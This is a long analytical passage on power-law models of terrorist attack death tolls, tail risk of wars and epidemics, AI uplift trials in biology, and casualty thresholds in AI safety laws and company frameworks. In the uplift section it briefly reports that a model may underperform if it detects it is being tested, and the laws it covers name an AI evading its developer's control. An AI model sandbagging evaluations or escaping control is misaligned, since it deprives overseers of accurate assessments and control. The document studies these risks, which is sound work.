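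There is better evidence that clusters merge and break up. *Simple fusion-fission quantifies Israel-Palestine violence and suggests multi-adversary solution* (Huo, Manrique and colleagues, 2024) uses data on members of the Provisional IRA who had worked on an operation together or were close friends, relatives or spouses. Clusters of these linked members formed and dissolved over time. This supports part of the model, but it doesn't show that larger clusters killed proportionally more people.

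### From a single exponent to a range

Exponents differ too much between conflicts for 2.5 to fit them all, so Johnson's group has used versions of the model that predict other values. The 2005 paper already included a parameter for how well large units hold together. By changing it, the group could reproduce an α of 1.8 early in the Iraq war and one near 2.5 later. *Universal patterns underlying ongoing wars and terrorism* (2006) reports that the model still gave 2.5 after several changes to its rules, such as letting more than two units merge at once. Versions with several insurgent groups, or with one group having a home advantage, gave values between 1.5 and 3.5.

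The 2024 paper predicts a narrower range for α, from 2.0 to 2.5. If fighters can form ties at any distance, by phone or online, any member of one cluster can link with any member of another, and α is 2.5. If they deal only with people nearby, clusters merge only where their edges meet. On a flat surface, the edge of a cluster grows with the square root of its size. In Clauset and Wiegel's formula, that lowers a from 1 to ½ and α from 2.5 to 2.0.

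The exponents for violence in and around Israel and the Palestinian territories broadly fall within this range. But Huo and colleagues cite exponents from 1.37 to 5.21 worldwide. They conclude that the region is a special case in which the merging and breaking up of groups is unusually clear. A more natural conclusion is that the mechanism, at least in this form, doesn't explain terrorism in general.

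The exponent for violence in Gaza and the West Bank fell from 2.6 to 2.0 after 7 October 2023. Huo and colleagues attribute this to fighting on a grid-like battlefield where long-range communication had become dangerous. But heavy air strikes on a crowded territory could also have fattened the tail, and their model does not include weapons.

The same model predicts that if break-ups become very rare, one giant cluster will suddenly form. Huo and colleagues fitted this version to the membership of anti-Israel communities on Telegram, a messaging service, and dated the giant cluster to 6 October 2023, the day before the Hamas attack. They made the fit after the attack, so it isn't a forecast. If they are right, the largest attacks could come from a process that a power law fitted to smaller attacks doesn't describe.

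In *Patterns in Conflict Dynamics in Yemen and Syria*, Abdou and Johnson (2026) return to the wider range of 1.5 to 3.5. Using records of deadly events from 2023 to 2025, they estimate that α was mostly between 2.5 and 3.5 in both countries, with temporary falls that seemed to come before the largest battles. They infer that fighters usually operated in small clusters and that larger clusters became sturdier before those battles. They don't compare the power law with other curves, and they acknowledge that the model averages over different weapons and targets. They also didn't separately measure how well the clusters held together. The range is wide enough to include most of the exponents that researchers have found, so without such a measurement, an estimate inside it is weak evidence for the model.

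### Saperstein's objections

The physicist Alvin Saperstein criticised the merging model in *A Comment on the Power Law Relation Between Frequency and Severity* (2010) and the planning-time model in a longer article the same year. He saw little evidence that a suicide bombing that kills fifty people in a market takes much longer to plan than an attack on a patrol that kills a few bystanders. This is a serious objection, because most attacks in the tail are roughly the size of the market bombing. He also argued that authorities put more effort into stopping frequent small attacks in combat zones than into stopping rare large ones elsewhere. That is less damaging, since the model only requires longer plots to have more chances to fail.

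He argued against the merging model, saying that large teams often kill few people while lone suicide bombers sometimes kill many. He also rejected the assumption that cell sizes settle into a steady state, because terrorist campaigns end in victory or defeat.

Saperstein's alternative was to include the victims. People also gather in groups that form and dissolve, at markets, prayers and workplaces, and he assumed that the sizes of these groups follow the same power law as the sizes of terrorist cells. He argued that if deaths are proportional to the number of attackers multiplied by the number of potential victims, they follow that law too. This is only approximately true, because when two independent quantities follow power laws with an α of 2.5 and a minimum of one, the exponent of their product approaches 2.5 only at very large sizes. Between 10 and 1,000 it would look like about 2.3,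 which is still close to the observed value. His version can explain how a single attacker in a crowd kills many people, but it still needs the steady state that he had criticised.

In *A Novel Explanation of the Power-Law Form of the Frequency*, Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2010) replied to the journal comment to correct what they called "a few small mistakes". The debate has remained largely theoretical because planning times and cell sizes are poorly documented.

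### Pooling different kinds of attack

A mix of different kinds of attack can have a fat tail even if no single kind does. For example, a mix might contain 15,625 attacks that kill 3 people on average, 625 that kill 30, 25 that kill 300 and one that kills 3,000, with sizes within each kind following a thin-tailed exponential curve. On average, about 1,030 of these attacks would kill at least 10 people, 41 at least 100 and 1.6 at least 1,000. Each tenfold increase in size makes attacks about 25 times rarer, as in a power law with α at 2.4. This resemblance ends past the largest kind of attack, and the expected number of attacks with at least 100,000 deaths is practically zero, far below what the power law predicts.

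The example works because each class is ten times as deadly as the one before and 25 times rarer. Pooling doesn't explain why deadlier kinds of attack would be rarer in that proportion. The planning-time model is one possible explanation, if the classes are defined by planning time.

If the classes themselves follow power laws, the one with the lowest α makes up most of the attacks above some size, however rare it is overall. Under the casualty fits for each weapon, chemical or biological attacks make up about 1 per cent of the expected attacks with at least 100 casualties, but 84 per cent of those with at least 100,000. A weapon can therefore be very rare among recorded attacks and still account for most of the extreme risk. These shares are as uncertain as the exponent used to calculate them, and the calculation assumes no upper limit on casualties.

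If each kind of attack follows its own power law, the combined distribution should also become fatter-tailed at larger sizes, because the kinds with low exponents make up a growing share of the attacks. In the worldwide record, the tail if anything gets thinner at larger sizes. Either the curves for individual kinds of attack steepen at large sizes, or the kinds with the fattest tails are too rare to have had a visible effect yet.

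Pooling attacks that use different weapons can't fully explain the fat tail, because individual weapon types have fat tails too. Pooling across tactics and places is a better candidate explanation. Clauset and Wiegel report that the power law doesn't hold when researchers separate attacks by region or by tactic, such as hostage-taking or assassination.

City size does not appear to explain the fat tail, although it once looked promising. The power law for large American cities has an α of 2.36, almost the same as the one for deaths per attack. If attackers chose cities at random and killed the same share of residents in each, death tolls would have the same exponent as city populations. But when Clauset and colleagues compared deaths with the populations of the cities attacked, the correlation was only 0.2, with a standard error just as large.

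Standard political and economic differences between countries don't explain the tail either. The regression based on Li's model never predicted as many as 10 deaths for an attack, and its highest prediction for all the deaths in one country in one year was below 16. A country's past attacks strongly predicted how many more it would suffer, but not how deadly each one would be.

### Telling the explanations apart

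The most useful missing evidence is data on failed plots. Duck of Minerva's *On The Ecology of Human Insurgency*, a critique of the *Nature* paper, points out that media reports omit attacks that insurgents planned and abandoned, as well as many that they attempted without success. Under the planning-time model, if α is 2.4, a plot with ten times the potential severity should be about 25 times less likely to survive. Among completed attacks, the logarithm of the death toll should rise linearly with planning time. Under the merging model, deaths should instead rise in proportion to the number of people in the cell.

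Comparing groups that use several types of weapon would help too. If organisation determines the tail, one group's bombings and shootings should have similar exponents, and different groups using the same type of weapon could have different ones. If weapon technology determines it, the pattern should be reversed. Few groups have carried out enough large attacks with more than one type of weapon for a precise comparison.

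In a 2010 blog post, *On the frequency of severe terrorist attacks; redux*, Clauset wrote that the explanation is almost surely a mix of strategic choice and the physical constraints on planning and carrying out attacks. That seems likely, but how a new technology would change attack sizes depends on the balance between the two.

If the merging model is right and a new weapon doubles the deaths caused by cells of every size, the exponent α stays at 2.5 and attacks above any given size in the tail become about 2.8 times as common. If the planning-time model is right and the weapon makes potential severity grow 40 per cent faster, while plots fail at the same rate, α falls from 2.4 to 2.0. Attacks a hundred times as large were about 630 times rarer and are now only 100 times rarer, so the largest attacks see the greatest proportional rise in frequency.

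The two models also differ in how much they imply that restricting particular weapons would help. If the weapon determines how fast severity can grow, restricting the weapons with the lowest exponents would prevent a disproportionate share of the largest attacks. If organisation matters more, a capable group denied one weapon may cause similar harm with another. Clauset and colleagues warn that attackers are likely to switch weapons in this way.

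## Can the curve be extended to attacks larger than any on record, or to attacks planned with AI?

A fitted power law assigns a probability to any death toll, but far beyond the largest attack on record that probability is little better than a guess. Three curves that fit the record about equally well give probabilities for a million deaths that differ by a factor of nearly 900. An attack on that scale would almost certainly need a nuclear weapon or a contagious pathogen, and no terrorist has caused mass deaths with either. Extending the curve to attacks planned with AI would also require knowing how much AI changes the number of attempts, their chance of success and the harm each successful attack does. Researchers have some laboratory evidence on the chance of success and very little on the other two.

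### Ceilings

A power law has no upper limit. The fit to RAND-MIPT, with α at 2.4, gives every attack in the tail a tiny chance of killing more people than are alive. Real attacks have a ceiling, the largest number of deaths that an attack of a given kind could physically cause. A bomb can kill only people within its reach, but a contagious disease can kill people who were nowhere near the release. No weapon's ceiling can exceed the world's population, about 8 billion.

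The effect of the ceiling depends on α. The table shows the average size of an attack when a power law stops at different ceilings.

| Ceiling | Average deaths, α = 2.4, x_min = 10 | Average casualties, α = 1.5, x_min = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 33 | 100 |
| 1 million | 35 | 1,000 |
| 8 billion | 35 | 89,000 |
| none | 35 | infinite |

If the exponent α is 2.4, attacks that kill more than a million people account for only 1 per cent of expected deaths, so capping attacks at a million deaths hardly changes the average. If α is 1.5, the exponent for casualties in chemical and biological attacks, the average is the square root of the ceiling. The average is then 100 casualties if the ceiling is 10,000 and about 89,000 if it is 8 billion, so an analyst can't estimate it without knowing roughly where the ceiling is.

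### The shadow mean

Wars have a similarly fat tail, and Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, proposed a way to estimate their true average death toll. They collected 565 armed conflicts from AD 1 to 2015 that each killed more than 3,000 people, and scaled each toll to the 2015 world population of 7.2 billion. China's Three Kingdoms wars, which may have killed 38 million people, or 19 per cent of humanity at the time, become 1.35 billion deaths on this scale. Fitting an ordinary fat-tailed distribution to the scaled tolls gives an infinite mean, which is impossible because a war cannot kill more people than are alive.

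Their method has four steps:

1. Choose a lower limit L, such as 145,000 deaths, and a ceiling H, the world population.
2. Replace each death toll Y with φ(Y) = L − H × ln((H − Y) / (H − L)).
3. Fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the transformed tolls.
4. Convert the fitted curve back into deaths and calculate its mean. Cirillo and Taleb call the result the shadow mean, because it isn't visible in the data.

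The second step barely changes the tolls of most wars but greatly increases those near the ceiling. A toll of 73 million becomes 73.4 million, 3.6 billion becomes 5.0 billion, and 99 per cent of humanity becomes 33 billion. Because the transformed toll has no upper limit, standard tail methods apply to it. Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, say that this transformation differs from simply cutting the curve off at H mainly because it is smooth.

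For wars with at least 145,000 scaled deaths, the extreme-value index ξ is 1.59, with a standard error of 0.13. That corresponds to an α of 1.63, not far from the 1.53 that Clauset found for battle deaths. The shadow mean is

E(Y) = L + (H − L) × e^c × c^(1/ξ) × Γ(1 − 1/ξ, c)

where c = σ/(ξH), σ is the scale of the fitted curve, and Γ is the upper incomplete gamma function, which statistical software can calculate.

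| Wars with at least | Sample mean | Shadow mean | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 scaled deaths | 12.8 million | 36.8 million | 2.9 |
| 145,000 scaled deaths | 17.7 million | 36.9 million | 2.1 |
| 500,000 scaled deaths | 28.8 million | 56.5 million | 2.0 |

The sample mean tends to be too low because much of the true mean comes from the rarest and largest wars, which most records don't include. A chapter by both men in Taleb's book *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) puts the true mean higher, at three or more times the sample mean. The exact ratio is uncertain. Putting the published ξ and σ into the formula gives about 30.5 million for the middle row instead of 36.9 million, which would make the ratio 1.7.

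The analyst has to choose the ceiling because the method can't estimate it from the data. For wars, the choice matters little. When Cirillo and Taleb raised the ceiling, H, from 7.2 to 9 billion, the shadow mean rose only to 40.4 million. For truck bombs, the world population would be far too high a ceiling, and nobody has a well-founded alternative.

Unreliable ancient death tolls are another weakness. Cirillo and Taleb accept that the usual figure for the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China, 13 million, could be ten times too high. They randomly removed up to 10 per cent of the larger wars, 100,000 times, and ξ stayed above 1 in more than 99 per cent of the samples. This test guards against a few bad entries, but not against the possibility that chroniclers exaggerated the tolls of most ancient wars. Scaling the tolls to the modern population would multiply any such exaggeration.

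### Three curves at a million deaths

Clauset and Woodard couldn't tell whether a power law, a stretched exponential or a log-normal best describes attacks with at least 10 deaths. The next table extends all three curves to larger attacks. The two alternatives match the power law at 100 deaths and come close to Clauset and Woodard's published probabilities at 2,749 deaths. Each entry, calculated from these curves, is the expected number of attacks of that size among a million attacks that kill at least 10 people.

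| Deaths | Power law, α = 2.4 | Stretched exponential | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 100 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| At least 1,000 | 1,600 | 1,100 | 800 |
| At least 3,000 | 340 | 180 | 100 |
| At least 10,000 | 63 | 23 | 8 |
| At least 100,000 | 2.5 | 0.3 | 0.04 |
| At least 1 million | 0.1 | 0.003 | 0.0001 |

At 3,000 deaths, the power law predicts about three times as many attacks as the log-normal. RAND-MIPT has only 994 attacks in the tail, so the power law predicts 0.34 attacks of that size and the log-normal predicts 0.10, a difference too small for the data to show which curve is right. At a million deaths, the power law predicts nearly 900 times as many attacks as the log-normal. Better methods of fitting wouldn't help much, because the attacks that would distinguish the curves haven't happened.

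All three columns also assume that the same curve holds when the type of weapon changes. Explosives and firearms account for 87 per cent of the attacks with casualties in the 2007 data. Their curve could run smoothly to a few thousand deaths and then drop steeply near the most deaths these weapons can cause. Above that point, the frequency of attacks would depend on other weapons, and the fitted α could not be used to estimate it.

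### Nuclear weapons and contagious pathogens

The GTD contains no nuclear attacks, but this is weak evidence about the risk of one. If terrorists set off nuclear weapons at random at an average rate of 6 per cent a year, a 48-year record would still have a 5 per cent chance of containing none. That rate is about a thousand times the rate the power law predicts for attacks with at least 100,000 deaths. The record is therefore consistent with a true risk hundreds of times above the curve, or far below it.

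Contagious pathogens present the same problem. The deadliest deliberate uses of disease came from a state. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) cites records of Japanese attacks on Chinese towns during the Second World War that caused an average of 330 casualties each. One attack led to a regional outbreak that killed an estimated 30,000 people. The death toll from a contagious agent depends heavily on whether it spreads, and the terrorist record has almost no cases from which to estimate how likely that is.

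Millett and Snyder-Beattie nevertheless extended the curve for chemical and biological attacks, in a calculation that they labelled naive. With α at 1.5, the chance that an attack kills at least 5 billion people is

(5 billion)^−0.5 = 0.000014

or about 1 in 71,000. They assumed one attack a year and a one-in-ten chance that so large an attack would lead to human extinction. The result was an annual extinction risk of 1.4 in a million.

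This calculation extrapolates to five billion deaths, about a million times the largest toll in the fit, the 5,012 casualties recorded for the Tokyo sarin attack. Moving α by one standard error changes the chance per attack to about 1 in 800 (α = 1.3) or 1 in 6 million (α = 1.7). The exponent describes casualties, but Millett and Snyder-Beattie apply it to deaths. The Tokyo attack injured far more people than it killed, so the exponent for deaths is probably higher, which would make the risk estimated by this method lower.

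They acknowledged the uncertainty, and their other two methods gave very different answers. A survey at a 2008 conference gave a median estimate of a 2 per cent chance of extinction from an engineered pandemic by 2100, or roughly 2 in 10,000 a year. A calculation from the risks of laboratory research gave a risk of between 0.016 and 0.8 in a million a year. The highest of these estimates is more than 10,000 times the lowest. Millett and Snyder-Beattie wanted only rough orders of magnitude, to compare the value of different biosecurity spending, and the estimates are too uncertain for anything more precise.

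### What epidemics show

Natural epidemics have killed millions of people many times, so their record includes events of the sizes missing from the terrorist record. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, applied their shadow-mean method to 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. The median toll was 76,000 and the mean 4.9 million. For the 25 epidemics above 200,000 deaths, they estimated ξ at 1.62, which gives an α of 1.62 as well. At that α, epidemics ten times as large are only about four times rarer, while terrorist attacks ten times as large are 25 times rarer. The shadow mean for these large epidemics was 20.1 million deaths, compared with a sample mean of 13.9 million.

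They concluded that pandemics are so fat-tailed that past averages can't guide policy, and that planners should prepare for extremes. But their standard error for ξ is 0.52, so ξ could plausibly be below 1, in which case the mean would be finite even without a ceiling.

Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, reanalysed the same 72 epidemics and found that a log-normal fits them well. Artificial data he generated from that log-normal showed all the patterns that Cirillo and Taleb had read as signs of a power law. In a likelihood-ratio test, the log-normal fit significantly better than the power law, except when he used only the 21 largest epidemics, where the test couldn't distinguish the two. The power-law exponent also rose as he raised the size at which the fit started, as it would if the data were log-normal. The terrorism data may show the same rise.

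The choice between a power law and a log-normal again matters most at the extremes. On Corral's fits, about 1 in 35 epidemics with at least 33,000 deaths would kill a billion people under the power law, and about 1 in 240 under the log-normal. But even his log-normal, cut off at the 2020 world population, has a mean of about 11 million deaths, more than twice the sample mean. His criticism therefore weakens the claim that the mean is infinite more than it weakens the warning that the average past epidemic understates the danger.

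*Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021) supports the same conclusion with a larger record of 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945, 182 of which have known durations and death tolls. It measures intensity, which is deaths per year as a share of the world population. A generalised Pareto distribution fits the intensities over almost four powers of ten, with ξ at 1.40, or an α of 1.71. Intensity differs from total deaths, since a short epidemic can be more intense than a longer one that kills more people, so the two exponents for epidemics aren't directly comparable.

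Marani and colleagues found that the number of new epidemics per year varied ninefold, while the distribution of their intensity seemed stable. They estimate that an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza should now occur about once in 400 years, compared with once in 91 years at the rate of new epidemics around 1918. If new diseases emerged three times as often as they do now, the interval would fall to 127 years. The equivalent for the terrorism curve is a change in the number of attacks with α held fixed.

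In a conference abstract, Marani and colleagues extended their curve to a pandemic that kills most of humanity, assuming that a vaccine or treatment takes a year to arrive. They estimated that such pandemics would occur less than 12,000 years apart on average. A pandemic of this kind would be roughly 90 times as intense as the 1918 influenza, the most extreme in their data, so the estimate has the same weakness as extending the terrorism curve.

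Epidemic records are also an imperfect guide to deliberate releases. They include only diseases that spread, but many attempted releases would infect nobody, and the records can't show how many. Marani and colleagues excluded epidemics that vaccines or effective treatments had ended, along with everything after 1945, so their curve mostly describes a world without modern medicine.

On the other hand, Millett and Snyder-Beattie point out that natural selection often trades off a pathogen's deadliness against its ability to spread, and that people designing a pathogen needn't accept that trade-off. An attacker could also choose the place and time of release. Epidemics are good evidence that contagious disease has a fatter tail than bombings do, but not of how often anyone will try to start an epidemic or how often the attempt will work.

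### Attempts, success and harm

AI raises a different problem, because it could change the curve itself. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write the expected annual harm from one kind of attack as

E(H) = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average harm from a success. The harm due to AI is the difference between this product with AI and without it, added up over all kinds of attack.

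The same factors determine the curve. The number of attacks a year that kill at least x people is

N × P × S(x)

where S(x) is the share of successful attacks that kill at least x, and h is the average of that same distribution. Changing N or P moves the whole curve up or down without altering its slope. Changing the harm per success can either shift the curve towards larger tolls or make its tail fatter.

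The table compares three changes from a baseline power law with α = 2.4 above 10 deaths. In the last row, the number of attacks with at least 10 deaths stays fixed.

| Change | Attacks with at least 1,000 deaths | Attacks with at least 1 million deaths | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts, or the chance of success, double | × 2 | × 2 | × 2 |
| Every attack kills twice as many people | × 2.6 | × 2.6 | × 2 |
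| α falls from 2.4 to 2.2 | × 2.5 | × 10 | × 1.7 |

Expected deaths rise least in the last row, although attacks with a million deaths become ten times as common. An analyst who looked only at expected deaths would therefore consider a doubling of attempts worse. That ranking may be right for someone who wants to save the most lives on average, but it is wrong for someone mainly concerned with catastrophe.

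AI could also change the mix of weapons. If the number of chemical and biological attacks doubled, the total number of attacks would barely change, but the number of attacks with at least 100,000 casualties would nearly double, according to the casualty fits.

Some of these changes would show up in data sooner than others. If α fell from 2.4 to 2.2 for all attacks worldwide, about 200 attacks in the tail would be enough to detect it. With 2,000 deadly attacks a year, that would take little more than a year. A doubling of attempts would be harder to attribute to AI, because the number of deadly attacks already varies a lot over time. A change limited to a few groups working on pathogens would not appear in the data until one of them succeeded.

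### How much does AI help novices?

Most experiments on uplift, the increase in a person's ability to cause harm from using AI, concern part of P, namely whether AI helps people with little training do the technical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published laboratory trial. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 77 had the internet and large language models (LLMs) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 had only the internet. The companies' safety classifiers, which normally block dangerous requests, were off.

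The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to work through five tasks, which together modelled making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The organisers provided safety training and a fully equipped laboratory, but no protocols or technical help. Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) completed the three core tasks, a difference that chance could easily explain.

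The other results lean towards a small benefit. The AI group had higher success rates in four of the five tasks, including growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the internet group. It also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. In a model that pooled all five tasks, AI made success at a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues added this analysis after seeing how few people finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

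The trial therefore doesn't rule out a doubling of P. Even if ten people in the AI group had finished, twice as many as in the other group, the difference wouldn't have been statistically significant. But the trial does make a very large effect from those models unlikely. The participants' records suggest the benefit was small because the models gave usable instructions for growing cells but often recommended wrong sequences and materials for another task. Both groups also rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

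Results for computer-based tasks look very different. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports on 57 novices who answered biology questions and did coding tasks. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The review concludes that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. This is plausible, but the two studies differed in their tasks, participants and measures of success, which may explain part of the gap.

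Earlier laboratory work was too small to settle much. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, five of whom used ChatGPT o1 while trying to insert a gene into bacteria. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) summarises the result as a trend in favour of AI from an underpowered study.

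Newer evidence comes mainly from AI developers. Anterola and colleagues collected uplift results from system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models. In Anthropic's trials, people who used Claude Opus 4 wrote protocols that scored 1.82 times as high as those of people without it. The ratio was 1.97 for Opus 4.5, just below Anthropic's preset warning level of 2.0. Anthropic judged Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5 and found that it made more critical errors. For Mythos Preview, in April 2026, it reported that no plan both showed high uplift and was likely to succeed. OpenAI described the biological uplift from GPT-5.5, released the same month, as modest.

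These ratios are less precise than they look. Anterola and colleagues note that the samples were small and that Anthropic gave no confidence intervals, so the rise and fall could be noise. They add that a model may perform worse if it detects that it is being tested. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* lists a ratio of 2.53 for Opus 4, perhaps from a different trial or scoring method. We also can't put any of these ratios directly into the formula, because a protocol that scores twice as high isn't necessarily twice as likely to work.

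In the most recent trial, a small study described in Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), novices used either Beam, the company's new model, or Kimi K3, an existing one, to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. The difference between the two groups' results wasn't statistically significant, and Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift. The study can't establish that because it had no group without AI. It could show only whether releasing Beam would add to the help already available, and it was too small to do that reliably. None of the participants did any laboratory work.

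No published laboratory trial is therefore large enough to measure the effect of a 2026 model on novices. The trials also leave out other routes to harm. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that experts in neighbouring fields could use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge, and these experts would start with the practical skills that most novices in the trials lacked.

### Putting numbers on misuse

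Attempts to quantify the whole risk from AI misuse have progressed furthest for cyberattacks. Anterola and colleagues followed a six-step method that Murray and others published in 2025: define scenarios, build a model of each, estimate the risk without AI, choose indicators of AI capability, estimate uplift, and add up the results. For cyberattacks, they started from an estimate of about $500 billion in global damage a year. They used tests of AI models on simulated networks to help estimate an attack's chance of success. As an illustration, they estimated that making the most advanced models publicly available would add about $68 billion a year in harm.

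That figure is still a rough estimate. The $500 billion input has a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion, and Anterola and colleagues chose many of the other inputs themselves. The calculation also ignores defenders' use of AI. The researchers use it mainly to conclude that public access would add well over $1 billion a year.

For biological attacks, they set out the same structure but declined to produce a number. They divide an attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection, and multiply the chances of passing each stage:

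P = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₆

where each chance assumes that the attackers have passed all the earlier stages. If each were 50 per cent, P would be 1.6 per cent, and an AI model that made the first stage certain would raise it only to 3.1 per cent. If one physical stage stayed at 1 per cent, no amount of help with the others could raise P above 1 per cent.

This is the main argument for expecting little effect from AI that only supplies information. Anterola and colleagues give two reasons not to rely on it too heavily. Attackers may have several ways to complete a stage, and if two independent routes each have a 10 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 19 per cent. AI design tools and automated laboratories may also lower the physical barriers.

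They found the evidence too thin because none of the three factors is observable. Sophisticated biological attacks by modern terrorists are so rare that N is effectively zero in the data, nobody has observed P for a complete attack, and h is hypothetical. Experts can estimate these quantities, but there is no record of outcomes to check their estimates against. Tests of AI models don't fill the gap either. Leading models score about 52 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory knowledge, compared with about 22 per cent for human experts. But no test is at once hard enough for current models, widely accepted and relevant to every stage, and none measures the ability to deliver a weapon.

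Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, use the same three factors for catastrophic terrorism but judge only the likely direction of change in each, not its size. They think AI-assisted planning will probably increase both attempts and the success rate. They consider greater severity only a realistic possibility, because physical barriers to carrying out an attack remain. If they are right, AI is more likely to raise the whole curve than to fatten its tail. They assume that groups outside the major powers get access to sufficiently capable AI.

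Even with better estimates of attempts and success, severity would still be hard to model. Both models represent it with a single factor, but if the tail of biological attacks has an α below 2, average harm depends mostly on the largest possible death toll. A model of such attacks would need a full distribution of death tolls, with a separate maximum for contagious agents, and too few biological attacks are on record to estimate either.

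## What share of attacks and deaths lies above the thresholds in AI laws and company frameworks?

Laws in three American states treat an AI risk as catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. OpenAI's main safety framework sets its threshold at thousands of people, while Google DeepMind and Anthropic define their levels without specifying a number of deaths. Under the power law fitted to terrorist attacks, about 104 attacks in forty years would kill at least 50 people, and one or two would kill at least 1,000. Attacks that kill at least 50 account for about half of the expected deaths from attacks that kill ten or more. Attacks that kill at least 1,000 account for about a sixth, though this second share is much less certain.

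### The state laws

A casualty threshold is a number of deaths or injuries above which a law or company framework treats harm as catastrophic or severe. California's *SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model could play a significant part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people in one incident. It also counts large property losses, as do several of the other documents. A frontier model is a general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train.

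The number alone is not enough. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

1. giving expert-level help to create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon;
2. acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or, if a human did it, to murder, assault, extortion or theft;
3. evading the control of its developer or user.

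Explosives and firearms are not on the list. If an AI model helped someone build a truck bomb that killed 200 people, the attack would fall outside the definition unless the model had also acted on its own or escaped control. The definition also excludes information already publicly available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, has the same number and the same three causes, as does the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). Enforcement in New York begins in January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

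Earlier versions of the California and New York laws set higher thresholds. In July 2025, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described a draft of SB 53 that set the threshold at more than 100 people. The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered "critical harm" to 100 or more people, according to the Transparency Coalition's *Guide to the RAISE Act* (2025). Legislators would have to initiate any further change to California's threshold. SB 53 requires a state department to recommend updates to three of its definitions every year, but all three concern which models and developers the law covers.

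The 50-person threshold mainly determines which risks developers must assess and plan for. The laws also have a much lower threshold for reporting. A developer must report an incident that injures even one person if the developer lost control of a frontier model, or if someone stole or tampered with the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). California allows 15 days to report, and New York and Illinois allow 72 hours.

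### Europe and the companies

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, classifies risks by type, naming CBRN weapons, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It sets no threshold for the number of deaths.

OpenAI's two frameworks use different thresholds. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as "the death or grave injury of thousands of people", or very large economic damage. OpenAI writes that it set a high bar so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the EU, covers risks of more than 50 deaths in a single incident. It doesn't mention injuries alongside that number, but its definition is open-ended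 enough to include them. When OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026, it wrote that the *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026).

In practice, OpenAI bases its decisions on capability tiers. A model reaches the second CBRN tier in the governance framework if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. It reaches the third if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the engineering or synthesis of a biological threat without human intervention. OpenAI prioritizes biological tests because it considers biological threats potentially more severe.

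Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The April 2026 version adds lower "tracked" levels for risks that are significant but less than severe. Both kinds of level refer to what a model can do in a domain such as CBRN or cyberattacks, and neither definition includes a death toll. The 2025 version used the phrase "additional expected harm at severe scale" in its threshold for cyberattacks, and Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) applied the phrase to manipulation.

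DeepMind also considers how often related events have happened and how severe they were when it judges whether the remaining risk from misuse is acceptable. That is reasonable for cyberattacks, which are common. It works less well for biological attacks, because so few are on record that a low past death toll doesn't show that the risk is low.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has two levels for chemical and biological weapons. The lower level covers help with known weapons, and the higher level covers help with novel ones. Neither level depends on the number of deaths.

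| Document | Weapons or other causes | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois laws | CBRN weapons, unsupervised crimes or cyberattacks, loss of control | more than 50 killed or seriously injured |
| EU Code of Practice | CBRN, cyber, manipulation, loss of control | none |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | capability levels by domain | thousands killed or gravely injured |
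| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | CBRN, cyber, manipulation, loss of control | more than 50 killed |
| Google DeepMind | CBRN, cyber, manipulation, AI research and misalignment | none |
| Anthropic | known and novel chemical or biological weapons | none |

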